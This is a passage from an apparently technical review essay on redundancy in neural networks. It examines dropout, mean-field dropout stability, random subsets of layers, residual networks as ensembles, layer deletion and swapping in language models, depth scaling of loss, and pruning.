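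*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) calculates how much redundancy helps over many layers. If each dropout layer removes a fraction $D$ of the signal and the code has no redundancy, the information that gets through $N$ layers shrinks in proportion to $(1-D)^N$. With a suitably redundant code, it stays near $1-D$. For ten layers and a dropout rate of 0.1, this means about 35 percent gets through without redundancy and about 90 percent with it. Such a code relies on neither copies nor averages, since each unit carries something different and none is a spare.

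### Robustness without dropout

A more basic objection is that dropout trains a network to survive random losses. The network's robustness therefore shows only that a network can spread out its computation, or store copies, when trained to. Citing it as evidence that networks do so by default is circular.

The objection also applies to some evidence from outside dropout experiments. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that both BERT and GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1. Michel and colleagues pruned heads from BERT, and Gong and colleagues measured interactions between heads in GPT-2 small. Standard dropout zeroes individual numbers rather than whole heads, so neither model was trained with exactly these removals. Still, dropout may have produced some of the redundancy.

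Most recent large language models avoid this problem because their developers no longer use dropout. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) note an exception in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*: Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was still trained with it. A model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to overfit. When Liu and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.4 billion weights with and without dropout, those trained without it were better at predicting text and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering.

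Networks trained without dropout can also be robust. McGrath and colleagues observed later layers compensating for ablated ones in a language model trained without dropout. Mathematicians have proved a related result for very wide layers. Fornasiere and colleagues tested eight models of 8 to 36 billion weights that were trained without dropout, according to their documentation. They showed each model two sentences, applied dropout at every layer to the activations for one of them, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy stayed at 95 percent or higher up to a dropout rate of between 0.46 and 0.86, depending on the model.

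This test is easy because the question and the other sentence were undamaged. If the intact sentence is about the weather, a model can work out by elimination that the damaged one is about animals. When asked which sentence had been perturbed, all eight models reached about 80 percent accuracy or better at some dropout rate, and most reached 100 percent. A model can therefore answer an easy question correctly even when its internal state has changed substantially.

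Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, kept a random 20 percent of the units in the next-to-last layer of an image network and trained a new classifier on them. On CIFAR-10, it came within 5 percent of the accuracy of a classifier that used the whole layer. Training the network with dropout had almost no effect on this redundancy. Because the new classifier was trained on the remaining units, the experiment shows that the information is widely available in the layer, but not that the original network would have kept working without the other units. The redundancy also varied with the task. Discarding 90 percent of the units lowered accuracy by about a tenth on CIFAR-10, while discarding only 20 percent did so on a task with 102 kinds of flowers.

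 (In both cases the classifier kept at least 90 percent of the accuracy it reached with the whole layer.)

A few studies compare otherwise similar networks trained with and without dropout. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) trained small networks on logic problems with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. As the rate rose, more of the information in the hidden layers was available from several neurons at once, and less of it depended on particular neurons.

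Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many distinct features a layer represents. They used a second network to separate the layer's activity into features, then computed

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity. If ten features are equally active, $F$ is 10, and if one dominates, $F$ is close to 1. Dropout lowered this number by up to half in small networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant encoding uses up capacity, which leaves room for fewer features. That would be true of copies, averages and codes alike.

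Liu and colleagues come closest to testing localization in language models. They tried to change facts stored in BERT models, reasoning that a fact stored in one place should be easier to overwrite. With MEND, a method that edits weights, the models trained without dropout were slightly but reliably easier to edit. With ReFT, which changes a model's internal vectors but not its weights, there was no significant difference. They hypothesize that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact. However, they did not count the copies, and a single representation spread over many weights might resist editing just as well.

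## Averaging over the neurons of a wide layer

A network can tolerate random losses that it never met in training if its layers are wide and its neurons behave almost independently. The case for averaging is strongest here, because for some networks it is a theorem. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, start with a network that has one layer of $N$ neurons and the output

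$$f_N(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ has input weights $w_i$, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ and an output weight $a_i$. Suppose we keep only $M$ of the neurons and divide by $M$ instead of $N$. Let $L_N$ and $L_M$ be the expected squared errors before and after. The network is *$\varepsilon$-dropout stable* if

$$|L_N - L_M| \le \varepsilon$$

The name refers to the damage, since the training doesn't involve dropout. Shevchenko and Mondelli prove that, with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, the trained network is dropout stable with

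$$\varepsilon = C(T)\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log M}+z}{\sqrt{M}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\big(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z\big)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of each training step, $D$ is the number of weights in $w_i$, and $T$ is the number of steps multiplied by $\alpha$. If the steps are small enough, the second term is negligible and the damage depends on how many neurons remain, not on how many there were originally. Cutting a layer from a million neurons to a thousand then does no more damage than cutting one from ten thousand to a thousand.

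The proof assumes that the starting weights of different neurons are independent draws from one distribution, and that training uses each example only once. It also assumes that the labels, the starting values of $a_i$ and the function $\sigma$ are bounded, and that $\sigma$ is smooth, though a second version of the theorem allows unbounded $\sigma$. Most importantly, it assumes that we choose which neurons to keep without looking at the trained weights.

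### Why a random part can stand in for the whole

Before training, the neurons are independent by construction. At each step, a neuron's update depends on its own weights, the current example and the network's error on that example. The other neurons affect the update only through the output, which is an average over all $N$ neurons. As $N$ grows, this average fluctuates less, and its course over training becomes practically fixed in advance. The neurons then have almost no influence on each other's random variation, so they stay almost independent. Physicists call this kind of description a *mean-field* limit, because each particle responds only to the average effect of the others.

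After training, the neurons therefore resemble $N$ independent draws from a single distribution, and the output is a sample mean. Averaging any $M$ of them, chosen at random, gives another sample mean with the same expected value. Opinion polls work for the same reason. A thousand random voters predict an election about equally well in a small country and a large one, although no single voter's choice approximates the national result. The neurons can also differ greatly from one another.

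The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, while the squared error of an average shrinks as $1/M$. Both rates appear if we expand the change in loss:

$$L_M - L_N = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_M-f_N)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f_N)(f_M-f_N)\big]$$

The first term, the sampling error, is of order $1/M$. The second is of order $1/\sqrt{M}$ for a particular subset, but it can have either sign and cancels out over many random subsets.

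Shevchenko and Mondelli also removed half the neurons from every layer of trained networks. With 3,200 neurons per layer, the error on handwritten digits rose from under 2 percent to about 3, and on CIFAR-10 photographs from under 14 percent to under 16. With 12,800, the error rose by 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on digits, 1 point for a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points for a four-layer one. The CIFAR-10 networks took their input features from a pretrained image network. All these networks had an unbounded $\sigma$ and a different loss function from the one in the theorem, so the effect doesn't require all of the theorem's assumptions.

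They made the same measurement before training, and the damage shrank with width in much the same way. An untrained network computes nothing useful, so dropout stability alone isn't evidence that training has distributed a computation. The stability comes from the independent starting weights, and training preserves it.

### How practical networks differ

Dividing by $N$ partly determines whether the computation is distributed. The weights stay bounded over any fixed training time, so each neuron contributes at most a constant divided by $N$. Removing four neurons from a wide enough layer therefore changes its output very little, even if we choose the four whose removal does the most damage. Contrary to this prediction, removing the four neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama has a large effect.

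Width is not sufficient without the right scaling. Suppose we divide the sum by $\sqrt{N}$ instead, and the neurons' initial contributions are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. At any width, the initial output then has variance 1, and removing half the neurons and doubling the contributions of the rest changes it by an amount that also has variance 1. This scaling leads to *lazy training*, in which the weights stay close to their starting values, so the discrepancy persists. Wu, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2023), in *Mean-field analysis for heavy ball methods*, note that a lazily trained network can't learn new features. Practical networks do learn features, which favors the mean-field description, but they don't usually use the scaling in the theorem.

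Deeper networks are harder to analyze. For networks with at least three hidden layers, Shevchenko and Mondelli have to freeze the first and last layers, and the number of remaining neurons has to be large compared with the dimension of the input. Wu and colleagues cover three-layer networks in which every layer learns, and a training method with momentum, which is closer to common practice. They also find that in deeper mean-field networks with independent starting weights, most of the middle layers *degenerate*, meaning that all the neurons in a layer compute the same function. Such neurons are interchangeable simply because they are identical. Neurons in real image networks differ from one another, as Zhou and colleagues' detectors for beds and waterfalls show.

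The theorems don't cover attention heads, and a layer usually has too few heads for this kind of averaging to be precise. With 16 heads, $1/\sqrt{M}$ is still 0.25, and the published bound multiplies this by a constant $C(T)$ that grows exponentially with $T^3$.

### Random chunks of a trained layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) provide evidence from more realistic networks in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They trained a fully connected network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories). The last hidden layer had 512 neurons in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks and 1,024 in the CIFAR-100 network. They then kept a random *chunk* of this layer, set its other neurons to zero and measured the error on new images without retraining. They did this 500 times for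 each chunk size.

From each chunk's error they subtracted the error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks, as an estimate of the best that extra width could achieve. Above a critical chunk size $w^*$, the remainder followed

$$\text{error}(w) - \text{error}_\infty \propto w^{-1/2}$$

The critical size was about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Performance deteriorated faster below that size, while above it a chunk of $w$ neurons did about as well as a whole network trained at width $w$.

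Doimo and colleagues interpret the exponent as a sign of averaging, since the uncertainty of a mean of $m$ independent measurements falls as $m^{-1/2}$. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the error need not fall at the same rate as the noise. Noise in the scores makes some correct classifications wrong and some wrong ones correct. If roughly equal numbers of images lie just on either side of the boundary, these effects nearly cancel, and the extra error is proportional to the square of the noise, or $1/m$. Earlier work that they cite did find an exponent of −1 in networks trained without *weight decay* (a penalty on large weights), and they suggest that this penalty might explain the difference. The range of sizes is also narrow. On CIFAR-10 it runs from about 100 neurons to 512, over which $w^{-1/2}$ falls by a factor of only 2.3.

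They also tested directly whether a chunk contains the information in the rest of the layer. They fitted a linear map that predicts all the neurons' activity from the chunk's:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{layer}} = A\,x_{\text{chunk}}$$

Chunks above the critical size explained nearly all the variance. That would be likely even without copied features, because a layer trained to separate ten categories tends to gather its activity around ten points, which a few dozen neurons can usually locate. The map's remaining errors are more informative. Below the critical size, different neurons' errors were correlated, so the chunk was missing something the neurons had in common. Above it, the average correlation fell almost to zero, as expected if the chunk has captured everything the neurons share and only independent noise remains.

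*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis that describes the same experiments at greater length, reports how these correlations changed during training. On CIFAR-10, they fell until about the 160th pass through the data, when the full network first classified every training image correctly. Over the next 20 passes, the larger chunks also reached zero training error, and the full network's error on new images fell from 4.8 to 3.9 percent. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding error fell from 19.4 to 17.6 percent.

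Making only the last layer wider did not produce the effect. When the last layer stayed at 128 neurons and the rest of the network grew, chunks as small as 16 neurons were enough. The redundancy therefore depends on the capacity of the whole network, not just the layer where it appears.

Without weight decay, the error no longer followed the $-1/2$ law and the correlations stayed high. A plausible reason is that weight decay, like dropout with a linear reader, favors splitting a weight between neurons that carry the same signal. But *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) reports that in very wide two-layer networks, dropout's penalty persists only at learning rates of order $1/N$, which are impractically small.

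The other condition is that the network fits its training data perfectly. On ImageNet, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the standard number, misclassified about 8 percent of its training images. It showed none of the signs of independent copies, and a chunk of 4,096 neurons wasn't enough to reconstruct the layer. Most large language models don't fit their training text perfectly either, so this evidence for averaging may not extend to them.

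### Which tasks and classes suffer

Nanda and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet and still found that random subsets of the next-to-last layer worked well. These results are compatible, because they trained a new classifier on each subset and mostly gave it easier tasks than ImageNet. Their measure of *diffused redundancy* is the largest fraction of neurons one can discard at random while keeping, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy:

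$$DR = 1 - \frac{m_{\min}}{N}$$

where $m_{\min}$ is the smallest sufficient number of neurons. Multiplying their fractions by the layer widths gives the number of neurons needed for 90 percent of the full accuracy:

| Network | Layer width | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
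| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

On the two tasks with fewer classes, between about 50 and 200 neurons were enough, although the widths differ by a factor of more than ten. This is roughly what the mean-field theorem would lead one to expect, since only the number of survivors should matter. On the two harder tasks the number ranges from 192 to 1,638, so the rule breaks down. (The figures are approximate, because Nanda and colleagues tested only a few subset sizes.)

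The redundancy disappeared in networks trained with a narrow final layer. When that layer had only eight neurons, a classifier needed about 90 percent of them. Random subsets of neurons also did much better than the same number of random mixtures of neurons. There would be little reason to expect this difference if the layer spread its information evenly over all directions and single neurons had no special role.

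In other work on text, how much can be removed also depends on the task. Language models can turn a passage into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding that randomly deleting up to half of an embedding's numbers does little harm to search and classification. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two models classified texts almost as well with only the first 8 numbers of each embedding. Search and similarity judgments were more sensitive, and one model, E5-large, lost about 13 points when its embeddings were reduced to 128 numbers.

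Average accuracy hides how unevenly the damage is spread across classes. When Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, most of the loss in accuracy was in a few classes, and the predictions became more uniform. This might mean that some classes depended on a small number of neurons, but averaging over neurons can also produce uneven losses. If the correct score leads by 1 for one class and by 3 for another, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 overturns the smaller lead 16 percent of the time and the larger one 0.1 percent of the time.

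### When copies and averages coincide

Doimo and colleagues call a chunk above the critical size a *clone* of the layer, and describe the network as averaging over its clones. Dividing the layer's width by the critical size gives about ten clones for the digits and five for each CIFAR task. Described this way, the layer seems more like a few spare copies than a large collection of interchangeable neurons.

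The clones are not separate modules, however. If the CIFAR-10 layer consisted of five fixed copies, each needing all of its own 100 neurons, a random chunk of 100, or even a random half of the layer, would practically never contain a whole copy. Since nearly any chunk of 100 works, whatever the layer duplicates must exist in smaller pieces scattered across it.

Suppose a layer of 500 neurons represents 20 features, with 25 noisy copies of each. A random chunk of 50 neurons will miss at least one feature about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for a chunk of 100. Performance therefore improves quickly until the chunk includes every feature, then more slowly, because additional neurons only reduce the noise. This example reproduces both regimes that Doimo and colleagues observed, and it involves both copying and averaging.

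The same equation can describe both arrangements. Suppose each estimate in the averaging equation is the correct value $g$ plus independent noise of variance $s^2$, so that the average of $m$ survivors has a mean squared error of $s^2/m$. Without noise, a single survivor gives exactly $g$, so the equation also describes parallel copies. With noise, the number of survivors needed depends on how much error the rest of the network can tolerate. If it can tolerate a mean squared error of 0.01, one survivor is enough when $s^2$ is 0.01, but 100 are needed when $s^2$ is 1. For a classifier, dividing by the number of survivors hardly matters, because shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change which is highest.

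Information theory gives a similar sliding scale. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define an average degree of redundancy, which is roughly the number of single neurons that can each supply a typical piece of information about a target $Y$:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For 100 noisy copies of a normally distributed signal of variance 1, $\bar r$ is about 50 when the noise variance is 0.01, 15 when it is 1, and 1.4 when it is 100. The change is gradual, with no sharp boundary between copying and averaging.

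Gutknecht and colleagues pair this with an average degree of *vulnerability*, the number of single neurons whose loss would make a typical piece of information unavailable. Three perfect copies have redundancy 3 and vulnerability 0. If any two of three neurons determine the answer but no single neuron reveals anything about it, both measures are 0. So a layer can survive the loss of any one neuron without copying or averaging, as with the codes that dropout can favor.

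They also found that, in a small digit classifier, a neuron's contribution to vulnerability predicted the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The prediction isn't perfect, partly because the later weights may not be set up to use the removed neuron's information even when the remaining neurons also contain it.

Removing chosen neurons can still reveal how many copies of a feature there are. In the layer with 20 features, deleting 250 random neurons would leave around 12 copies of each feature, but deleting the 25 neurons that represent one feature would eliminate it. The experiments on chunks and diffused redundancy tested random subsets, so they can't rule out this kind of concentrated damage. Zhou and colleagues did find such damage when they removed chosen units, but their network was right only about half the time, so it may have fit its task too poorly to develop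 many copies of each feature.

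## Averaging over layers

The neurons in a layer compute in parallel, but the layers run in sequence. In an older kind of network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so removing one layer gives the next an input unlike any it received in training. Layers can contribute to an average only if each one adds to a running total, as transformer layers add to the residual stream.

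This additive design comes from image recognition, where networks that use it are called *residual networks*. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed viewing such a network as a collection of many shorter ones. Each block $i$ adds its output $f_i$ to its input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

For two blocks, substitution gives

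$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)$$

In a residual network with two blocks, a signal can pass through both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them.

Veit and colleagues tested this view on CIFAR-10 photographs. Deleting any layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. They also tested a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, which had been trained without dropping any layers. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting 10 blocks at random raised the error from about 6 percent to about 20 percent, and deleting 20 blocks did severe damage. Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually. The accuracy of an *ensemble*, which averages the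 predictions of several models, also declines gradually as it loses members.

They also found that the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, travels mostly along paths through 5 to 17 blocks. These make up only 0.45 percent of all paths. If we delete $d$ blocks, the fraction of paths of length $x$ that survives is

$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting blocks removes a smaller share of short paths than of long ones. With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, about 34 percent of paths of length 5 survive, compared with 10 percent at length 10 and 0.04 percent at length 27, the most common length. When Veit and colleagues retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which limits training to fairly short paths, the error was 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for ordinary training.

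### Why deletion doesn't establish averaging

The expansion into $2^n$ separate terms is exact only if the blocks are linear, as one referee pointed out in the reviews of the paper published by the NeurIPS conference (2016), so the paths aren't separate models whose outputs the network adds up. If $f_2$ squares its input, then $f_2(1+2)$ is 9, but $f_2(1)+f_2(2)$ is 5. Another referee objected that the paper never defined an ensemble, and thought that its experiments supported the claim that residual networks "behave like" ensembles, but not that they are ensembles. Veit and colleagues thank the reviewers for suggesting the paper's title.

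A third referee offered a simpler explanation, that each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the outputs. Deleting a single block would then be harmless even if every block added something different. The referee also noted that the experiments couldn't rule out an "echo chamber", an ensemble whose members all vote the same way. Such blocks would be closer to parallel copies than to noisy estimates.

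Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the same results by successive refinement. In their account, the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and later blocks improve it without changing what the features represent. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is approaching, then the average error should be zero at every block:

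$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

In a 50-layer network shown 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four groups of blocks, and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. The narrowing is weak evidence because, if $A_i$ is the value after the group's last block, even a random walk gets closer to its endpoint as it approaches the last step.

Deletion and reordering can't distinguish refinement from averaging. If each of ten layers moves an estimate halfway toward the correct value, an initial error of 1 shrinks to about 0.001. Deleting any one layer leaves an error of about 0.002, and reordering the layers has no effect. Yet the layers don't make independent estimates, since each one's output depends on the error left by the layers before it.

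*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) trained a 14-layer network with ten residual functions side by side in each block. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42 percent, almost the same as the 6.37 percent of a 110-layer residual network with as many weights. A shallow network can therefore be about as accurate as a deep one, but this result doesn't show whether the deep network computes its answers in the same way.

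### Language models with layers deleted, swapped or run in parallel

Language models tolerate some of the same treatment. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of openly available research models. They report that the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. However, deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

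Swapping two layers in the middle of the network, which keeps both but changes the input each receives, did less harm than deleting one. The middle layers are therefore not simply idle. Lad and colleagues hypothesize that the models form ensembles of shallow subnetworks, especially in their second half, where they convert features into predictions. GPT-2 was the more robust family, but its training with dropout may have added redundancy, and deleting one of its layers removes fewer weights.

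Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tested more directly whether a layer needs its predecessor's output. If $g_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, two consecutive layers normally compute

$$x + g_k(x) + g_{k+1}\big(x+g_k(x)\big)$$

Running them in parallel gives both the same input:

$$x + g_k(x) + g_{k+1}(x)$$

They applied this and other changes to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers:

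| Change | Layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.2 |
| Random order | 15–25 | 9.1 |
| All in parallel | 17–27 | 9.3 |
| Parallel pairs | 4–29 | 9.1 |

The model still works in each case, which would be hard to explain if every layer built a new representation from the previous layer's output. Calvo González and colleagues infer that several layers work at the same level of abstraction. But the damage isn't negligible, since an increase in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about a third.

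Deleting layers increased perplexity more than running them in pairs did. Deleting a layer removes its output from the input to all later layers, while running two layers in parallel only prevents the second from using the first's output. Much of a middle layer's contribution must therefore reach the output without passing through the next layer.

Replacing neighboring layers with a single layer that averaged their weights worked no better than deleting layers. The layers may still have similar functions, because two layers can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and averaging would then mix the weights of unrelated neurons and disrupt the computation. *SHARP* (2025) found that one MLP layer could replace the next once some additional "recovery" parameters were trained. Using one layer to replace several adjacent ones required more data and worked less well. Neighboring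 layers are therefore similar enough for one to be adapted to replace another, but these experiments don't show that they are interchangeable without additional training.

### How loss depends on depth

Averaging also implies a numerical prediction about deeper networks. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) test it in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, where they compare three ways a model might use its layers.

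In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds a higher level of abstraction from the one below, so a deeper model adds new levels, and simple inputs should need fewer layers than complicated ones. In *procedural assembly*, the layers follow a smooth path from input to output in small steps, and more layers follow it more accurately. In *ensemble averaging*, each layer approximates the whole transformation with some error, and the errors partly cancel.

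The last two differ in how the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) should fall with the number of layers $\ell$. Along a smooth path, each step introduces an error of order $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, $\ell$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{\ell}/\ell^2 = \ell^{-3/2}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so it should fall as $1/\ell^3$. With averaging, each layer contributes an error of order $1/\ell$, so the total is about $\sqrt{\ell}/\ell = \ell^{-1/2}$ and the loss should fall as $1/\ell$.

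Liu and colleagues first measured how far each layer turns the residual stream. They computed the angle between $h_l$ and $h_{l+1}$, where $h_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, for about two million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the stream by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by a similar angle of roughly 26 degrees. For most of the remaining 0.4 percent, the stream stopped changing early, but the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents rather than especially simple words.

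Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which the middle layers turned the stream shrank roughly as $1/\ell$, while the first and last layers kept turning it by large angles. Added depth therefore seems to divide the same work into smaller updates, which is evidence against compositional assembly in most layers. The angles between each update, $\Delta h_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$, and the next were also large, whereas neighboring updates on a smooth path should point in similar directions. The results were qualitatively similar in Qwen-2.5 and OPT models, although several of the last layers in OPT seemed to perform a fixed operation of their own.

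For the loss itself, they used data from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of model size and data. They fitted

$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-\alpha_m} + B\,\ell^{-\alpha_\ell} + C\,D^{-\alpha_D}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, $m is the width$ and $D$ is the amount of training data. The fit determines $L_0$, the exponents and the constants $A$, $B$ and $C$. It used the 203 points left after excluding the 40 with the highest losses. The depth exponent $\alpha_\ell$ was $1.2 \pm 0.3$, consistent with averaging and six standard errors below the 3 expected for a well-trained smooth path. Counting only the $\ell-2$ middle layers gave $1.1 \pm 0.2$.

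The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4 percent, but it may not separate depth from width reliably. The deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, with depth growing roughly as $m^{0.67}$, so a benefit of width could be mistaken for a benefit of depth. Refitting to 200 random resamplings of the data gave an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. It is unclear why this estimate is so much more precise than the main one.

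### Students and teachers

Since no one knows in advance which regime a language model uses, Liu and colleagues built small networks in which they could control the regime. A "teacher" with 128 residual MLP layers generated the correct outputs, and "students" with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce them. The networks had no attention heads. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so the teacher moved its input along a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent random weights, and the path was closer to a random walk.

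With independent weights, the students' loss fell approximately as $1/\ell$. Their layers made updates of similar size, and neighboring updates were nearly perpendicular. With shared weights, the loss fell approximately as $1/\ell^3$ once training had converged. Liu and colleagues then gave the students a more accurate way of following a smooth path. This raised the exponent to about 4 when the teacher's layers shared weights, but left it near 1 when they didn't.

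An important gap in the comparison is that incomplete training on a smooth path might produce the same exponent as averaging. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and they kept it much longer when the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked. Language models often have to predict peaked distributions, and developers may stop training them before the loss levels off. The fitted formula has separate terms for depth and data, but none for an interaction between them.

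Liu and colleagues conclude that inverse depth scaling is "probably" due to similar layers averaging out their errors, but say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms. They also allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group.

Their evidence for such groups comes from one prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", in Pythia-12B. They added noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, which disrupted the prediction "Seattle", then restored the stream at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it at the name worked in an earlier group of layers, and restoring it at "downtown" worked in a later group. The amount of recovery varied from layer to layer within each group, and they interpret this variation as a sign of noisy, redundant storage. But the stream after any layer contains everything that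 earlier layers wrote, so restoring it after many successive layers could work even if a single layer had supplied the crucial information.

### Layers that oppose their predecessors

If layers make independent estimates of the same thing, their updates should agree slightly or be close to perpendicular. Suppose each update is $(\mu+\varepsilon_l)/\ell$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and $\varepsilon_l$ is an independent error with average squared length $\sigma^2$. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two updates is then approximately

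$$\frac{|\mu|^2}{|\mu|^2+\sigma^2}$$

which can be close to zero but not clearly negative.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found negative cosines between adjacent layers in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The average was about −0.2, an angle of 102 degrees, and some pairs reached −0.4. Cosines between random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama's residual stream would have a standard deviation of only 0.016. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or in slight agreement. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout might explain the difference.

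The opposition develops during training rather than being built into the architecture. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through pretraining, visible by 21 percent, and stronger later. It also depends directly on the previous layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up one layer's contribution before passing it to the next, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and scaling it down weakened the opposition.

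A layer can cancel some parts of the previous layer's output and amplify others. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. Many of the most prominent directions in the previous layer's output had a response near −1, which cancels the change completely, while others had a response near +0.5, which amplifies it. They propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the inappropriate ones, but they haven't tested this.

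Layers can respond to one another and still count as members of an average. Suppose three layers estimate a quantity as 12, 6 and 9, and each updates a running mean. After the first layer the total is 12, the second layer subtracts 3, and the third leaves it at 9, the mean of all three. If the first estimate were 15, the second layer would subtract 4.5, so it responds to the first layer while the result is still an exact average. But a layer that updates a running mean scales down everything already in the stream by the same proportion, whereas the layers in these models cancel some directions and amplify others.

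The $1/\ell$ law doesn't require full independence either. If the errors have variance 1, adjacent errors have a correlation of −0.2 and all others are uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the average is

$$\frac{1}{\ell}\left(1-0.4\,\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\right)$$

When there are many layers, this is about $0.6/\ell$. The opposition makes the average more accurate but doesn't change how the error scales with depth, so the same model could show both inverse depth scaling and correction between neighbors.

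The correction matters more for deletion experiments. It can steadily oppose what a layer writes, so the net loss from deleting that layer is smaller than the full signal it wrote. The next layer may also compensate by writing part of the missing signal, and Patrawala and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed a layer's contribution entirely. A small loss after deleting a layer may therefore reflect the next layer's response as well as any averaging.

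The two 2026 papers mostly measure different models. The depth exponent comes from Chinchilla, and the angles come from Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT. The closest match is between Qwen-2.5 and Qwen2, one of the families in which adjacent layers oppose each other. Both papers compare neighboring updates, one by the angle between them and the other by the cosine of that angle, so they should agree on any model they share. But Liu and colleagues treat large angles mainly as evidence against a smooth path. An angle of 102 degrees is also evidence against independent estimates with a shared mean, while an angle just below 90 degrees is compatible with them.

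## Pruning trained networks

Deleting a whole layer removes important and unimportant weights together. Most pruning methods instead select individual weights and set them to zero. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes simple methods of this kind as robust up to a *sparsity* of 50 or 60 percent, meaning that this share of the weights is zero. The result depends on which weights the method removes and on whether the remaining weights then change to make up for the loss, so it does not show that half of a language model is idle or spare.

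### How the methods choose weights

*Magnitude pruning* ranks the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero. Suppose a layer's weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and its inputs are independent and have equal variance. The smallest half of the weights accounts for only 7 percent of the output variance, compared with 50 percent for a random half.

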